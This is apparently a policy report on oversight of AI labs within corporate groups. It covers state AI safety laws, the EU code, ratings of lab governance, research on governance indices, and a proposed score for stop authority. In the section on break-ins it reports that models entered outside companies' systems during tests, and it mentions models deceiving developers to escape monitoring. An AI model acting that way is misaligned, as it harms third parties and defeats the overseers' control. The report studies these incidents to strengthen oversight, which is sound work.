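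Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. Whether an investor is an affiliate depends on what counts as control, which SB 53 does not define. An investor with 60% of the votes would surely qualify. One with 20%, a board seat and a contract to supply all the lab's chips is a harder case.

SB 53 is weakest on who makes decisions. A large developer's published framework must describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", and how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A lab could meet both requirements without naming a person, a board committee or anyone with the authority to stop deployment or internal use. The law does forbid materially false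 or misleading statements about whether the lab is following its framework, so what it publishes should be more reliable than a voluntary promise.

### New York: a list of owners

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original law identified large developers by their computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment switched the test to revenue and brought the law closer to California's. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, from the New York State Legislature, uses California's definition of an affiliate word for word.

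Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act defines "person", and the definition includes any "group of persons acting in concert". A regulator might argue that a parent and subsidiary that train a model together are a single developer, so both owe the Act's duties. No court has yet considered this argument.

The RAISE Act also requires large developers to file an ownership statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), if the developer or its "ultimate parent" is private, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer. If the owner or ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement need only list those who "beneficially own a fifty percent or greater interest in the large frontier developer".

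This should work for a simple private company but works poorly for corporate groups. A listed company's wholly owned subsidiary seems to come under both rules, because the developer is closely held and its parent is public. If the 50% rule applies, xAI's statement would name SpaceX but might not name Musk, who owned just under half of SpaceX's shares before its share sale. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes but about 13% of the shares. Counting votes instead of shares would cover Musk and Zuckerberg but not Page or Brin, because neither alone has half of Alphabet's votes.

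OpenAI could disclose less after selling shares to the public than before. While it is private, its statement should list both the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, since each has held about a quarter of OpenAI Group. If the Group goes public and the 50% rule then applies, the statement could leave out the Foundation, even though the Foundation appoints every director.

The New York office can fix much of this because it designs the form and may ask for further information. It could require the names of everyone able to appoint or remove a majority of the developer's directors, however few shares they own. It must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the law does not require it to publish the statements. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, but the exemption does not mention ownership statements, so a journalist would have reasonable grounds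 to request one. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is negligible for a company like Alphabet.

### Illinois: an auditor who asks who has power

Illinois became the third state with an AI safety law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first to require AI developers to hire independent auditors. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but California dropped the requirement from the final law.

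The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to have an audit every year from 1 January 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

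The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the law's requirements. Of the three state laws' provisions, this one comes closest to covering who may decide. A good auditor would ask whether the head of safety can delay a launch, and what happened the last time they tried. The auditor also checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. If the framework requires a named council to approve each release, the auditor can look for the approvals and find out who made the decisions, but a vague framework leaves much less to check.

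Whether an audit reaches the people who can overrule a lab inside a group depends largely on which legal entity is the developer. If Google LLC is the developer of Gemini, its senior personnel include Sundar Pichai, so the auditor can examine the person who can overrule the lab. If the developer is xAI's subsidiary, an auditor could report that its safety staff have ample authority without asking whether a SpaceX executive can override them. The Act does not limit the auditor to the developer's documents, so an auditor could ask for the parent's board minutes, but it is unclear whether the parent would have to hand them over.

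The same gap affects warnings from staff. An earlier version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires the company to provide a channel for anonymous reports and share them every quarter with "officers and directors of the large frontier developer". If the developer is a subsidiary, its parent's directors need not see the reports. If the developer is a limited liability company with no directors, the reports may reach only its managers.

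Illinois will also require ownership statements from January 2027, with the same 5% and 50% thresholds as New York. Developers must renew them every year, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands. An event like SpaceX's purchase of xAI would therefore require a new statement. A change like xAI's loss of benefit status could still go unreported, because the statements don't have to include legal form.

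### The EU Code: jobs for managers and directors

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply, and that the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules in August 2026. The code goes much further than the American laws in assigning responsibility inside a company.

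The European AI Office's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) divides the work among four roles, which closely resemble the three lines model with a board above it:

- oversight, by "a specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function" or by one or more suitable independent bodies;
- ownership of the risks, by executives who also run research or product development;
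- support and monitoring, by at least one executive who has no responsibility for those activities, such as a chief risk officer;
- assurance, by someone such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the overseers on whether the system works.

A company that follows this arrangement, as far as its risks call for it, is presumed to have met the code's requirement for clear responsibilities. It must also give the people who hold those responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is an unusual item to include, and it matters in a group where the parent divides the chips between safety tests and the next model.

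The code's wording leaves a corporate group a lot of freedom. The duties belong to the company that signs, which may not be the top company in the group. If Google's management body is responsible, Alphabet's directors need not be involved. The code also allows oversight by a "suitable independent body (such as a council or board)" instead, which might even let a company rely on a council of its own managers, depending on how strictly regulators read "independent". The commitment on responsibilities does not require the overseers to have stop authority.

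Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) warns that the code's compliance and audit structures may conflict with those a company already has. Such conflict is likely in a large group, where a chief risk officer may already be responsible for the whole business. Adding a second risk executive for the lab could blur responsibility, but leaving the work to the group's risk officer could mean nobody has time to examine the models.

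The laws and the code compare as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty | The developer | The developer | The developer | The company that signs |
| Ownership statement | No | Yes | Yes | Not in the safety chapter |
| Who may decide | General governance practices | General governance practices | The same, with an auditor's view of senior staff | Four roles at set levels of the company |
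| Deadline for a serious incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | Framework and model reports, with redactions | The same | The same, and a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risks |

The code also comes closest to requiring a record of who actually decided. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their handling of severe risks and show them to the AI Office on request. They need not compile this information until the office asks for it, and they need not publish it.

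### After the break-ins at outside companies

In 2026, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI entered outside companies' systems during tests. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have explained publicly how people in its corporate group found out. An account useful to an assessor would give the dates when someone first noticed and when the head of the lab heard, and would name whoever decided whether testing should continue. It would also show whether Alphabet's risk committee or Meta's Audit and Risk Oversight Committee learned of the incident in time to influence the response.

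OpenAI has disclosed more, including when its staff let the tests continue, but not when the Safety and Security Committee heard. When a company doesn't disclose this last point, outsiders are left knowing less about Google than about Meta, because news from Google's lab may pass through a council, the lab's head and Pichai before it reaches Alphabet's directors. In 2025, the head of Meta's lab reported directly to Zuckerberg, who chairs the board.

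The American laws probably would not have forced either company to report such an event, let alone how it handled the event internally. All three generally define a critical safety incident as one involving death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A model that broke into a company during a hacking test and did modest damage would usually fall outside these definitions.

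The EU code is broader. It requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, if the company's model was involved. Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but it must still report serious incidents under the AI Act itself. The code lists nine kinds of information for a report, such as the chain of events, the harm and the company's response. None specifically concerns when managers or directors found out.

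The code's reporting deadline could reveal this indirectly, because it runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. To show that it reported in time, a company has to establish who knew what on which day. In a group, it must also decide whose knowledge counts. The reporting period starts early if an engineer's suspicion is enough, but a slow chain of command could postpone the deadline if a senior manager has to confirm that suspicion.

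### How much to publish

Some of this information should stay confidential. A detailed account of how a model passed or failed a test for weapons knowledge could help someone misuse the model. People could threaten or try to deceive an engineer who has the power to halt a training run if the engineer's name were public. Directors might speak less freely or write less down if they expected their minutes to be published. In England, a parent that publicly claims to supervise its lab may also increase its risk of liability.

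These reasons apply mainly to technical details and junior staff. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing which board committee considered a model, when it did so, and whether it approved, delayed or changed the release. Competitors might learn that safety concerns caused a delay, but they can usually see that a product is late. OpenAI is not known to have suffered from Kolter's testimony about its delays.

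A better argument for confidentiality is that publication could change the decisions. If a listed parent had to announce every safety delay immediately, its share price might fall, and managers would have a reason to describe the delay as technical or to avoid consulting the committee. Publishing the decisions once a year, some months after they were made, would remove much of this pressure. Securities law might still require an earlier announcement if a delay mattered enough to investors.

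Penalties can also discourage labs from writing detailed frameworks. In New York, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A lab that promises a named council's approval before every launch takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate review". Legislators could remove the advantage of vague wording by requiring every framework to identify who approves releases and who can overrule them, including anyone at the parent company.

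Regulators and auditors can examine sensitive records for the public, as companies may point out. They can see more than a journalist and are better placed to judge technical evidence, but they may not examine the right things. No regulator had to tell the public when xAI gave up its benefit status, and none of the three state laws expressly requires anyone to ask whether a parent can overrule its lab's safety staff.

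All three laws let companies black out trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify what they removed as far as they safely can. From 2028, Illinois auditors will see both the redacted and unredacted versions of these documents. They could report whether a company also removed the names of decision-making bodies and the dates of their decisions, though the Act does not require them to.

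## How existing ratings score oversight

Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028. For now, outsiders who want a judgement on a lab's oversight rely mostly on two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI. The institute gives companies letter grades for their overall safety conduct, while SaferAI scores the text of their safety frameworks. Neither designed its rating for corporate groups, and the two disagree about some of the labs in those groups.

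### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index covers nine companies. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including governance and accountability. They used public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered, including Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI had answered the previous survey but did not answer this one. The evidence stops at 3 June, before SpaceX sold shares to the public and Demis Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive.

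Seven reviewers from universities and nonprofits then graded the domains they knew best. They applied absolute standards, so every company could in principle get an A. An A in governance requires clear and enforceable accountability at all levels, and an F means the company has no credible accountability framework. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

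Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of Google DeepMind's C- for governance reflects its ownership and how much reflects its treatment of staff.

The table shows the governance grades beside the institute's scores for whistleblowing policies and SaferAI's scores for risk governance. A dash means the assessor did not cover the company.

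| Company | Governance grade, July 2026 | Quality of whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | SaferAI risk governance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 5.6 | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | 15% |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.5 | – |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | 25% |
| Amazon | – | – | 21% |

Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai also received an F from the institute.

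### Five words on Google DeepMind's structure

Only one of the four governance indicators concerns a company's structure. It measures whether the company's legal form, ownership and duties allow it to put safety ahead of short-term financial pressure. Alphabet's board, its risk committee and its founders' votes could all count here, but the reviewers' evidence sheet describes Google DeepMind's structure only as a "For-profit company (part of Google)".

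Meta's entry is "For-profit company" and omits Mark Zuckerberg's majority of the votes. xAI's entry records its sale to SpaceX and the loss of its benefit-corporation status, but includes nothing about SpaceX's board. OpenAI and Anthropic get much longer entries because their structures are unusual. The expert reviewers may already know a good deal about Alphabet, but the index does not ensure that they all consider the same facts about it.

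The other three indicators assess how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Whistleblowing is part of oversight because staff can report concerns to directors without going through the managers they are criticising. The institute scores 29 features of each policy from 0 to 10. One is a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to the board's audit committee. Google and OpenAI scored 10 on this feature, while Anthropic and Meta scored 0.

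For whistleblowing, the institute does use the parent's documents. It gives Google DeepMind credit for the protections in Google's code of conduct and for Google's survey answers. It also lists disputes from elsewhere in Google. A sales employee in Britain said Google had made her redundant for reporting a manager's behaviour towards clients, but a judge dismissed her claims. Another dispute involved a former director at Google Cloud. Neither dispute concerned AI safety, but reviewers cited "retaliation complaints" among their criticisms of Google DeepMind. Disputes in other parts of Google can therefore count against the lab. However, the evidence on the lab's structure does not mention Alphabet's risk committee.

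The Future of Life Institute considers boards under a different domain, safety frameworks, where risk governance is one of four indicators. In that domain, reviewers criticised Google DeepMind for unclear decision-making authority and Meta for giving its board no power over deployment. The institute advises Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer, arrange an independent audit and clarify who makes decisions.

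Company structure and risk governance have little effect on the overall grade. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, these two would each determine about 4% of the total. If Google DeepMind's governance grade rose from C- (1.7 on the institute's scale) to B (3.0), its overall score would rise by a sixth of the difference, from 2.01 to about 2.23, and its overall grade would still be a C.

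Grades can also change when a company has done nothing new. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a D for governance in December 2025 and an F the following July, although the July evidence contains no whistleblowing case, leak or dispute involving the company. Between the two grades, two reviewers left the panel and one joined. Some reviewers saw nothing to evaluate in companies with no record, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. If a company publishes almost nothing, a small change in its grade may have more to do with who reviewed it than with what the company did.

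### SaferAI's reading of the frameworks

Staff at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management, took a narrower approach and read one document per company, its frontier safety framework. Their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first published December 2025, later revised), scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. Commitments worded "we will" score higher than those worded "we may".

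Risk governance makes up a quarter of the total score. Within it, decision-making counts for 25%, advice and challenge, audit, and board-level oversight for 20% each, culture for 10%, and transparency for 5%. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks would have scored 75%, so an impossible standard is not the only reason for the low scores.

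Two criteria cover board-level oversight, and each counts for half of that part:

- **A board committee.** The company's board should have a committee that oversees all decisions involving risk. Ideally this is a risk committee, but an audit committee or another designated committee also counts. At a minimum, the framework should mention an active role for the board.
- **Bodies outside the board.** The company should have other governing bodies that oversee decisions, such as a trust or council, and the framework should clearly describe their role and responsibilities.

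OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% for a board committee. Anthropic scored 25%, because its board approves changes to the framework and receives reports on models but has no designated risk committee. Microsoft and Magic, an American start-up, scored 10%. The other seven companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI, scored 0%.

For oversight by bodies outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% because its Long-Term Benefit Trust receives safety reports and learns of deployment decisions before they take effect. Google DeepMind scored 10%. Every other company scored 0%, including OpenAI, even though a foundation controls it.

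Neither criterion requires the power to stop a model. Anthropic's trust had no such power when the company announced it, yet it earned three-quarters of the available credit. The criteria also don't specify whose board counts when a lab belongs to a corporate group. Google DeepMind wrote the framework, but Alphabet's board is accountable for the lab.

A board committee also carries little weight in the total. A score sheet from July 2025, published by the Future of Life Institute, applies nearly identical criteria to five companies, and its weights give the following result:

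1. The committee criterion is 50% of board-level oversight.
2. Board-level oversight is 20% of risk governance, so the committee is 10% of risk governance.
3. Risk governance is 25% of the total, so the committee is 2.5% of the total.

The later study uses the same three weights. A board committee is worth 2.5% of the overall score, so OpenAI's 90% for its committee contributes 2.25 points to its overall score of 33%. A company with no board oversight of any kind could still score 97.5%. Covering the main risks described in the research literature is worth 5%, twice as much as a board committee.

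### Why Google DeepMind's score fell

In the July 2025 sheet, Google DeepMind scored 50% for oversight bodies outside the board and 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk. In the later study it scored 10% for each.

Google DeepMind had revised its framework in the meantime. Version 2.0, from February 2025, named three councils, one of them Google's. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues link this edit to the lower score for an advisory committee. The edit probably explains the other drop in score too, because they object that the new version mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without making clear whether these advise or oversee.

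The assessors also seem to have read the frameworks slightly differently the second time. OpenAI's framework has not changed since April 2025, but five of its twenty governance scores differ between the sheet and the study, mostly by one step on the scale. All twenty of Meta's scores stayed the same. The two Google DeepMind scores that fell dropped by two steps and four steps, more than a stricter reading would normally produce.

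Together the two falls took almost seven points off Google DeepMind's governance score. Small gains elsewhere, for instance on sharing information with governments, meant the score fell only from 16% to 12%.

The lower score is a fair measure of what Google DeepMind has promised. Version 3.0 no longer names the three councils listed in version 2.0, so readers can't ask which of them approved a model. The edit does not show that the councils stopped meeting or lost any authority. One summary in the study, apparently written before the change, still praises the lab for its number of governance bodies and lists all three councils.

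### AI Lab Watch and Stanford's transparency index

AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, focuses on technical work to avert catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the site was last updated in September 2025, before Alphabet had its risk committee and before SpaceX bought xAI. AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind at 20% overall and Meta at 5%, whereas SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments, while other ratings also credit research and published test results.

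The 2023 and 2024 editions of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index used 100 indicators to measure what a developer discloses about how it built a model, what the model can do, and how people use it. None covered who sits on the developer's board or who can halt a release. A company could score well by describing its training data in detail while keeping its decision-making secret.

Some of these ratings draw on others. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks, although the institute's own reviewers decide the grades. The institute also draws on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. If the institute and SaferAI both find a company's risk governance weak, they may be relying on the same evidence.

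### Written promises and actual conduct

Both assessors acknowledge their limits. The Future of Life Institute accepts that companies control most of the evidence, which makes it hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that publishes little. It cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, and that letting reviewers set their own weights reduces consistency somewhat.

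SaferAI's scores depend even more on what companies choose to write. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might do more or less than its framework promises. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although its framework promised to share such results. They also score whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. For example, OpenAI would still score 90% for having a board committee if the committee had never asked to delay a model.

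xAI's treatment of whistleblowers shows how far apart promises and other evidence can be. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for a culture of speaking up because its framework promised to protect whistleblowers. The institute looked for an actual policy, found none in public, and scored its quality at 1.0 out of 10. An investor who read only the 75% would have had no reason to ask about Devin Kim's claim that xAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns.

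Both organisations have interests a reader should know about. As the study discloses, SaferAI helped G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which then scored 38% for risk governance, second only to Anthropic's. The institute's 37 indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey. This is a reasonable test of openness, but it also encourages companies to cooperate with the institute.

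SaferAI's 2025 figures are also becoming outdated. They cover a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026, and Meta has since published a fuller framework. According to the institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so that update is the better source for current scores. The 2025 study still shows how the method treats corporate groups.

### Weak oversight, or documents kept at the parent

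Google DeepMind and Meta score below the median for risk governance even though their parents have audit committees, internal rules and long filings about their boards. Oversight of the labs may be weak, or the parents may describe it in documents SaferAI does not count. Stelling and colleagues raise the second possibility, suggesting that large companies may not have carried their existing governance over into their frameworks.

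Whistleblowing is the clearest evidence for the second explanation, because the two assessors used different documents to examine it. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 0% for a culture of speaking up because the company's framework does not discuss it. The institute read Google's code of conduct and survey answers and scored the policy 5.6 out of 10, almost level with Anthropic's. Meta likewise received 0% from SaferAI and 4.7 out of 10 from the institute. Both companies had whistleblowing rules but had not put them in their frameworks.

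Similarly, SaferAI scored Meta 0% for board committees because Meta's framework does not mention one, even though Meta has an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee and SaferAI accepts audit committees. Alphabet set up its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, a month after Google DeepMind revised its framework, so the framework could not have named that committee, but it could have named the audit committee Alphabet already had.

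Microsoft scored 50% for internal audit, the highest score of the 12, because it stated that its framework is subject to the parent company's wider governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". But the assessors could not tell whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff follow procedures.

We can estimate how much the missing documents matter by giving Google DeepMind similar credit for Alphabet's arrangements. In the table, we assume 50% for a board committee, 50% for internal audit, as at Microsoft, and 75% for publicly describing the governance structure, as at Amazon.

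| Criterion | Share of governance score | Actual score | Score with credit for Alphabet | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | 10% | 0% | 50% | 5.0 |
| Internal audit | 10% | 10% | 50% | 4.0 |
| Public description of governance | 1.7% | 10% | 75% | 1.1 |

With this credit, Google DeepMind's governance score would rise from 12% to about 22%, slightly above the median, and Meta's would rise from 15% to about 25%. These assumptions are fairly generous, since nobody outside Alphabet knows whether its auditors have ever examined a Gemini safety test. Even so, Google DeepMind would remain 27 points behind Anthropic, so the missing documents account for only about a quarter of the gap.

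Belonging to a group does not seem to lower a lab's score by itself. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon average 18% for risk governance. Anthropic, xAI, Magic and Cohere, which had no outside parent when SaferAI scored them, average about 20%. Without Anthropic, their average falls to 11%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that Anthropic is the exception and that free-standing companies do not generally document their governance better than labs inside groups.

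Some of the weakness is probably real. A thorough search of SpaceX's filings would do little to raise xAI's score, because SpaceX has no board committee dedicated to AI. The institute accepted a much wider range of evidence than SaferAI did, and Google answered its survey, but the institute still could not tell who at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Google has had several opportunities to name such a person or body, if one exists.

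## Building a score for group oversight and testing it

Existing AI ratings give little weight to whether anyone can stop a model, so an assessor who cares most about that would need a new score. Researchers and rating firms have scored the governance of ordinary companies for more than twenty years. Some of their scores predicted almost nothing, and the reasons can help anyone designing a new one.

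### What general governance indices found

In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick built the best-known index by checking about 1,500 large American companies for 24 rules, many of them defences against takeovers. A company got one point for each rule that weakened its shareholders' power over managers. From September 1990 to December 1999, an investor who held the companies with five points or fewer and bet against those with 14 or more would have earned 8.5% a year beyond what standard models of risk explain.

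The paper makes no strong claim about cause. Weak shareholder rights may have let managers waste money, but other observable differences between the companies could explain up to a third of the gap.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, suspected that most of the 24 rules were irrelevant. They picked six that shareholders had often voted against successfully, and checked the choice with six leading takeover lawyers:

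- staggered boards, where only about a third of the directors stand for election each year;
- poison pills, which in practice stop a bidder from buying a large stake without the board's consent;
- golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs after a takeover;
- limits on shareholders' power to change the bylaws;
- a requirement for more than a simple majority to approve a merger;
- the same requirement for changing the company's charter.

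Between 1990 and 2003, companies with none of the six rules outperformed those with five or six by about 7% a year. The other 18 rules had no link with poor returns or low company value. One weakness is that the shareholder votes came from 2003 and 2004, so investors may have opposed some rules because they had already seen companies with those rules do badly.

The link with returns did not last. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, found that neither index predicted returns from 2000 to 2008, although companies with bad scores were still worth less and performed worse. They think investors had learned to take governance into account when pricing shares. Diavatopoulos and Fodor, in *Does Corporate Governance Matter for Equity Returns?*, studied a longer period and found that the relationship reversed. They attribute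 part of the 1990s result to large companies and the Nasdaq bubble.

The underlying data also contained many errors. Talley (2021) reports in *Cleaning Corporate Governance* that he and his colleagues checked the 24-rule index against company charters and state laws and found it wrong more than 82% of the time. The link with returns became much weaker after they cautiously corrected the index. They had not yet retested the six-rule index. An assessor of AI labs can make such errors easier to find by publishing the evidence behind each score, as Stelling and colleagues did for all 780 of their scores.

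Neither index would be much use for the groups that own AI labs. Gompers and colleagues left out companies with dual-class shares because their voting arrangements vary too much to compare, which rules out Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. Strong shareholder rights also may not be good for safety. The OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors gives shareholders less power, but it helps protect the directors from investors who want a faster launch.

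### Whether commercial ratings predict trouble

The working paper *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) tested four commercial ratings of American companies as they stood at the end of 2005. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which also advises shareholders how to vote, rated 5,059 companies in the sample. GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) rated 1,565, The Corporate Library rated 1,906, and Audit Integrity, which focused on accounting, rated 6,714.

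If the four firms had measured the same thing, their ratings should have agreed. The correlation between ISS's and GMI's ratings was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The correlations for the other five pairs were between -0.01 and 0.08.

The researchers then looked at what happened to the companies afterwards, including whether they had to correct their published accounts or faced class-action lawsuits. ISS's rating had almost no predictive value. GMI's did best at predicting corrected accounts. The table shows how much GMI's rating helped predict corrections among 1,489 companies, 108 of which made them.

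| Basis for the prediction | Correcting companies identified, out of 108 | False alarms | All companies classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial data alone | 11 | 87 | 87.6% |
| Financial data and GMI's rating | 28 | 212 | 80.4% |
| Assuming that no company will correct its accounts | 0 | 0 | 92.7% |

Someone who ignored the data and trusted every company would have been right most often. Daines and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is a little unfair to GMI, because an investor may lose far more by missing a bad company than by avoiding a good one. A regulator deciding which labs to inspect would probably accept many false alarms too. Even so, the version published in 2010 concludes that the ratings did not predict well enough to support the claims most of the firms made for them. Gow's advice to the firms' clients was "Don't pay for this stuff," according to Gwynne's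 *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*.

Some evidence points the other way. Guest and Nerino (2019) found that a company's shares returned -1.14% over the three days around a downgrade by ISS, and they argue that the ratings contain independent information about governance. But a fall in the share price mainly shows that investors pay attention to ISS, not that downgraded companies went on to fail.

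Commercial ratings have changed since 2005. Three of the four firms merged in 2010, and MSCI, a large provider of share indices and ratings, bought the merged business in 2014. In recent years MSCI has started each company at ten for governance and deducted points for weaknesses in its board, pay, ownership and accounting. ISS now ranks companies against others in their market from 1 (lowest risk) to 10, based on the board, pay, shareholder rights, and audit and risk oversight. The 2005 results may not hold for these newer methods. A relative ranking would suit AI labs badly in any case, because there are few of them and the best of a weak group would still score well.

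### An illustrative score

The score below is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. Its five components are information, expertise, independence, stop authority and disclosure. Most come from the parts of oversight that Rosenbacke et al. and others describe. An assessor applies the score to one body, such as a board committee, and marks each component from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table describes the evidence for three of the levels.

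| Component | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information reaching the board | It hears about serious problems only by chance or from the news | Managers report on model risks on a fixed schedule | Auditors or safety staff also report directly, and minutes show that reports arrive before decisions |
| Expertise | No member or adviser understands AI models or safety management | At least one member has a technical or safety background | Members have both backgrounds, and the body has hired its own advisers |
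| Independence | The people under review can remove its members | Most members are formally independent, but a controlling owner can replace them | Most members have no ties to the lab, and nobody under review can remove them |
| Stop authority | It can only advise | It has a written power to halt releases but has never used or rehearsed it | Its power covers training, internal use and release, and it has used or rehearsed it under outside observation |
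| Disclosure | Nothing is public about who decides | Its members and powers are public | It also publishes its decisions, after a delay, and how many changed after a challenge |

If there is no public evidence for a component, the assessor writes "not disclosed" instead of a number. GMI used a similar third answer alongside yes and no. Assessors also need a consistent rule for what a document leaves out. A committee's stop authority is 0 if its charter lists its powers and doesn't include halting a model, but "not disclosed" if nobody has published a list of its powers.

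The assessor can then calculate the total twice, once with 0 in the gap and once with 1, and report both. Scoring every gap as 0 would penalise a secretive lab twice, once under the missing component and again under disclosure.

### Averages and weak links

Suppose that Lab A has a well-informed and expert committee that can only give advice, while Lab B's committee is mediocre in every respect.

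| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expertise | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Independence | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Stop authority | 0 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | **0.60** | **0.50** |
| **Geometric mean** | **0** | **0.50** |
| **Minimum** | **0** | **0.50** |

Lab A's five marks add up to 3.0, so their average is 0.60. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five marks, so a single zero makes it zero. The minimum is the lowest mark. Lab A therefore ranks ahead on the average but behind on the geometric mean and the minimum.

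An average is right when one component can make up for another. For example, a committee with little expertise can manage quite well if outside evaluators explain their findings clearly. A geometric mean is better when the components make each other more useful. A minimum is better when the lack of any one component makes the rest useless.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that high marks fully compensate for low ones in an average but only partly in a geometric mean, which gives a low scorer more reason to improve its weakest area. The handbook also points out that the weights in an average determine how much of a gain in one area offsets a loss in another. With equal weights, a lab could make up for losing 0.3 in stop authority by gaining 0.3 in disclosure, a trade that hardly anyone concerned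 about a dangerous model would accept.

But a geometric mean is extremely sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. If the assessor gave Lab A 0.1 instead of 0 for stop authority, perhaps because its committee can delay a launch by a day, the lab's geometric mean would jump from 0 to 0.50 and match Lab B's. The minimum would rise only to 0.1.

A reasonable headline score is the lowest of the marks for information, independence and stop authority, because oversight fails if any one of them is missing. Expertise and disclosure can be reported alongside it, because a committee can hire experts, and a secretive committee can still halt a model, although outsiders will find it harder to know whether it would.

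### Scoring the lab and its parent

In a corporate group, the assessor should score the lab's bodies and the parent's bodies on separate sheets. If the lab is a division, the entry for its own board is "not applicable" rather than 0. Combining the sheets is difficult. For example, a lab's safety council might see every test result but only be able to advise, while the parent's board can stop anything but is told very little.

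| Body | Information | Stop authority | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's safety council | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent's board | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Best mark from either body | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

No single body in the group both knows about the problem and can act on it, so the group should get the result of its best single body, 0.1, instead of the result in the last row. If a binding rule sent the council's objections to the board before every launch, the board's mark for information might rise to 0.7, which would raise the group's result.

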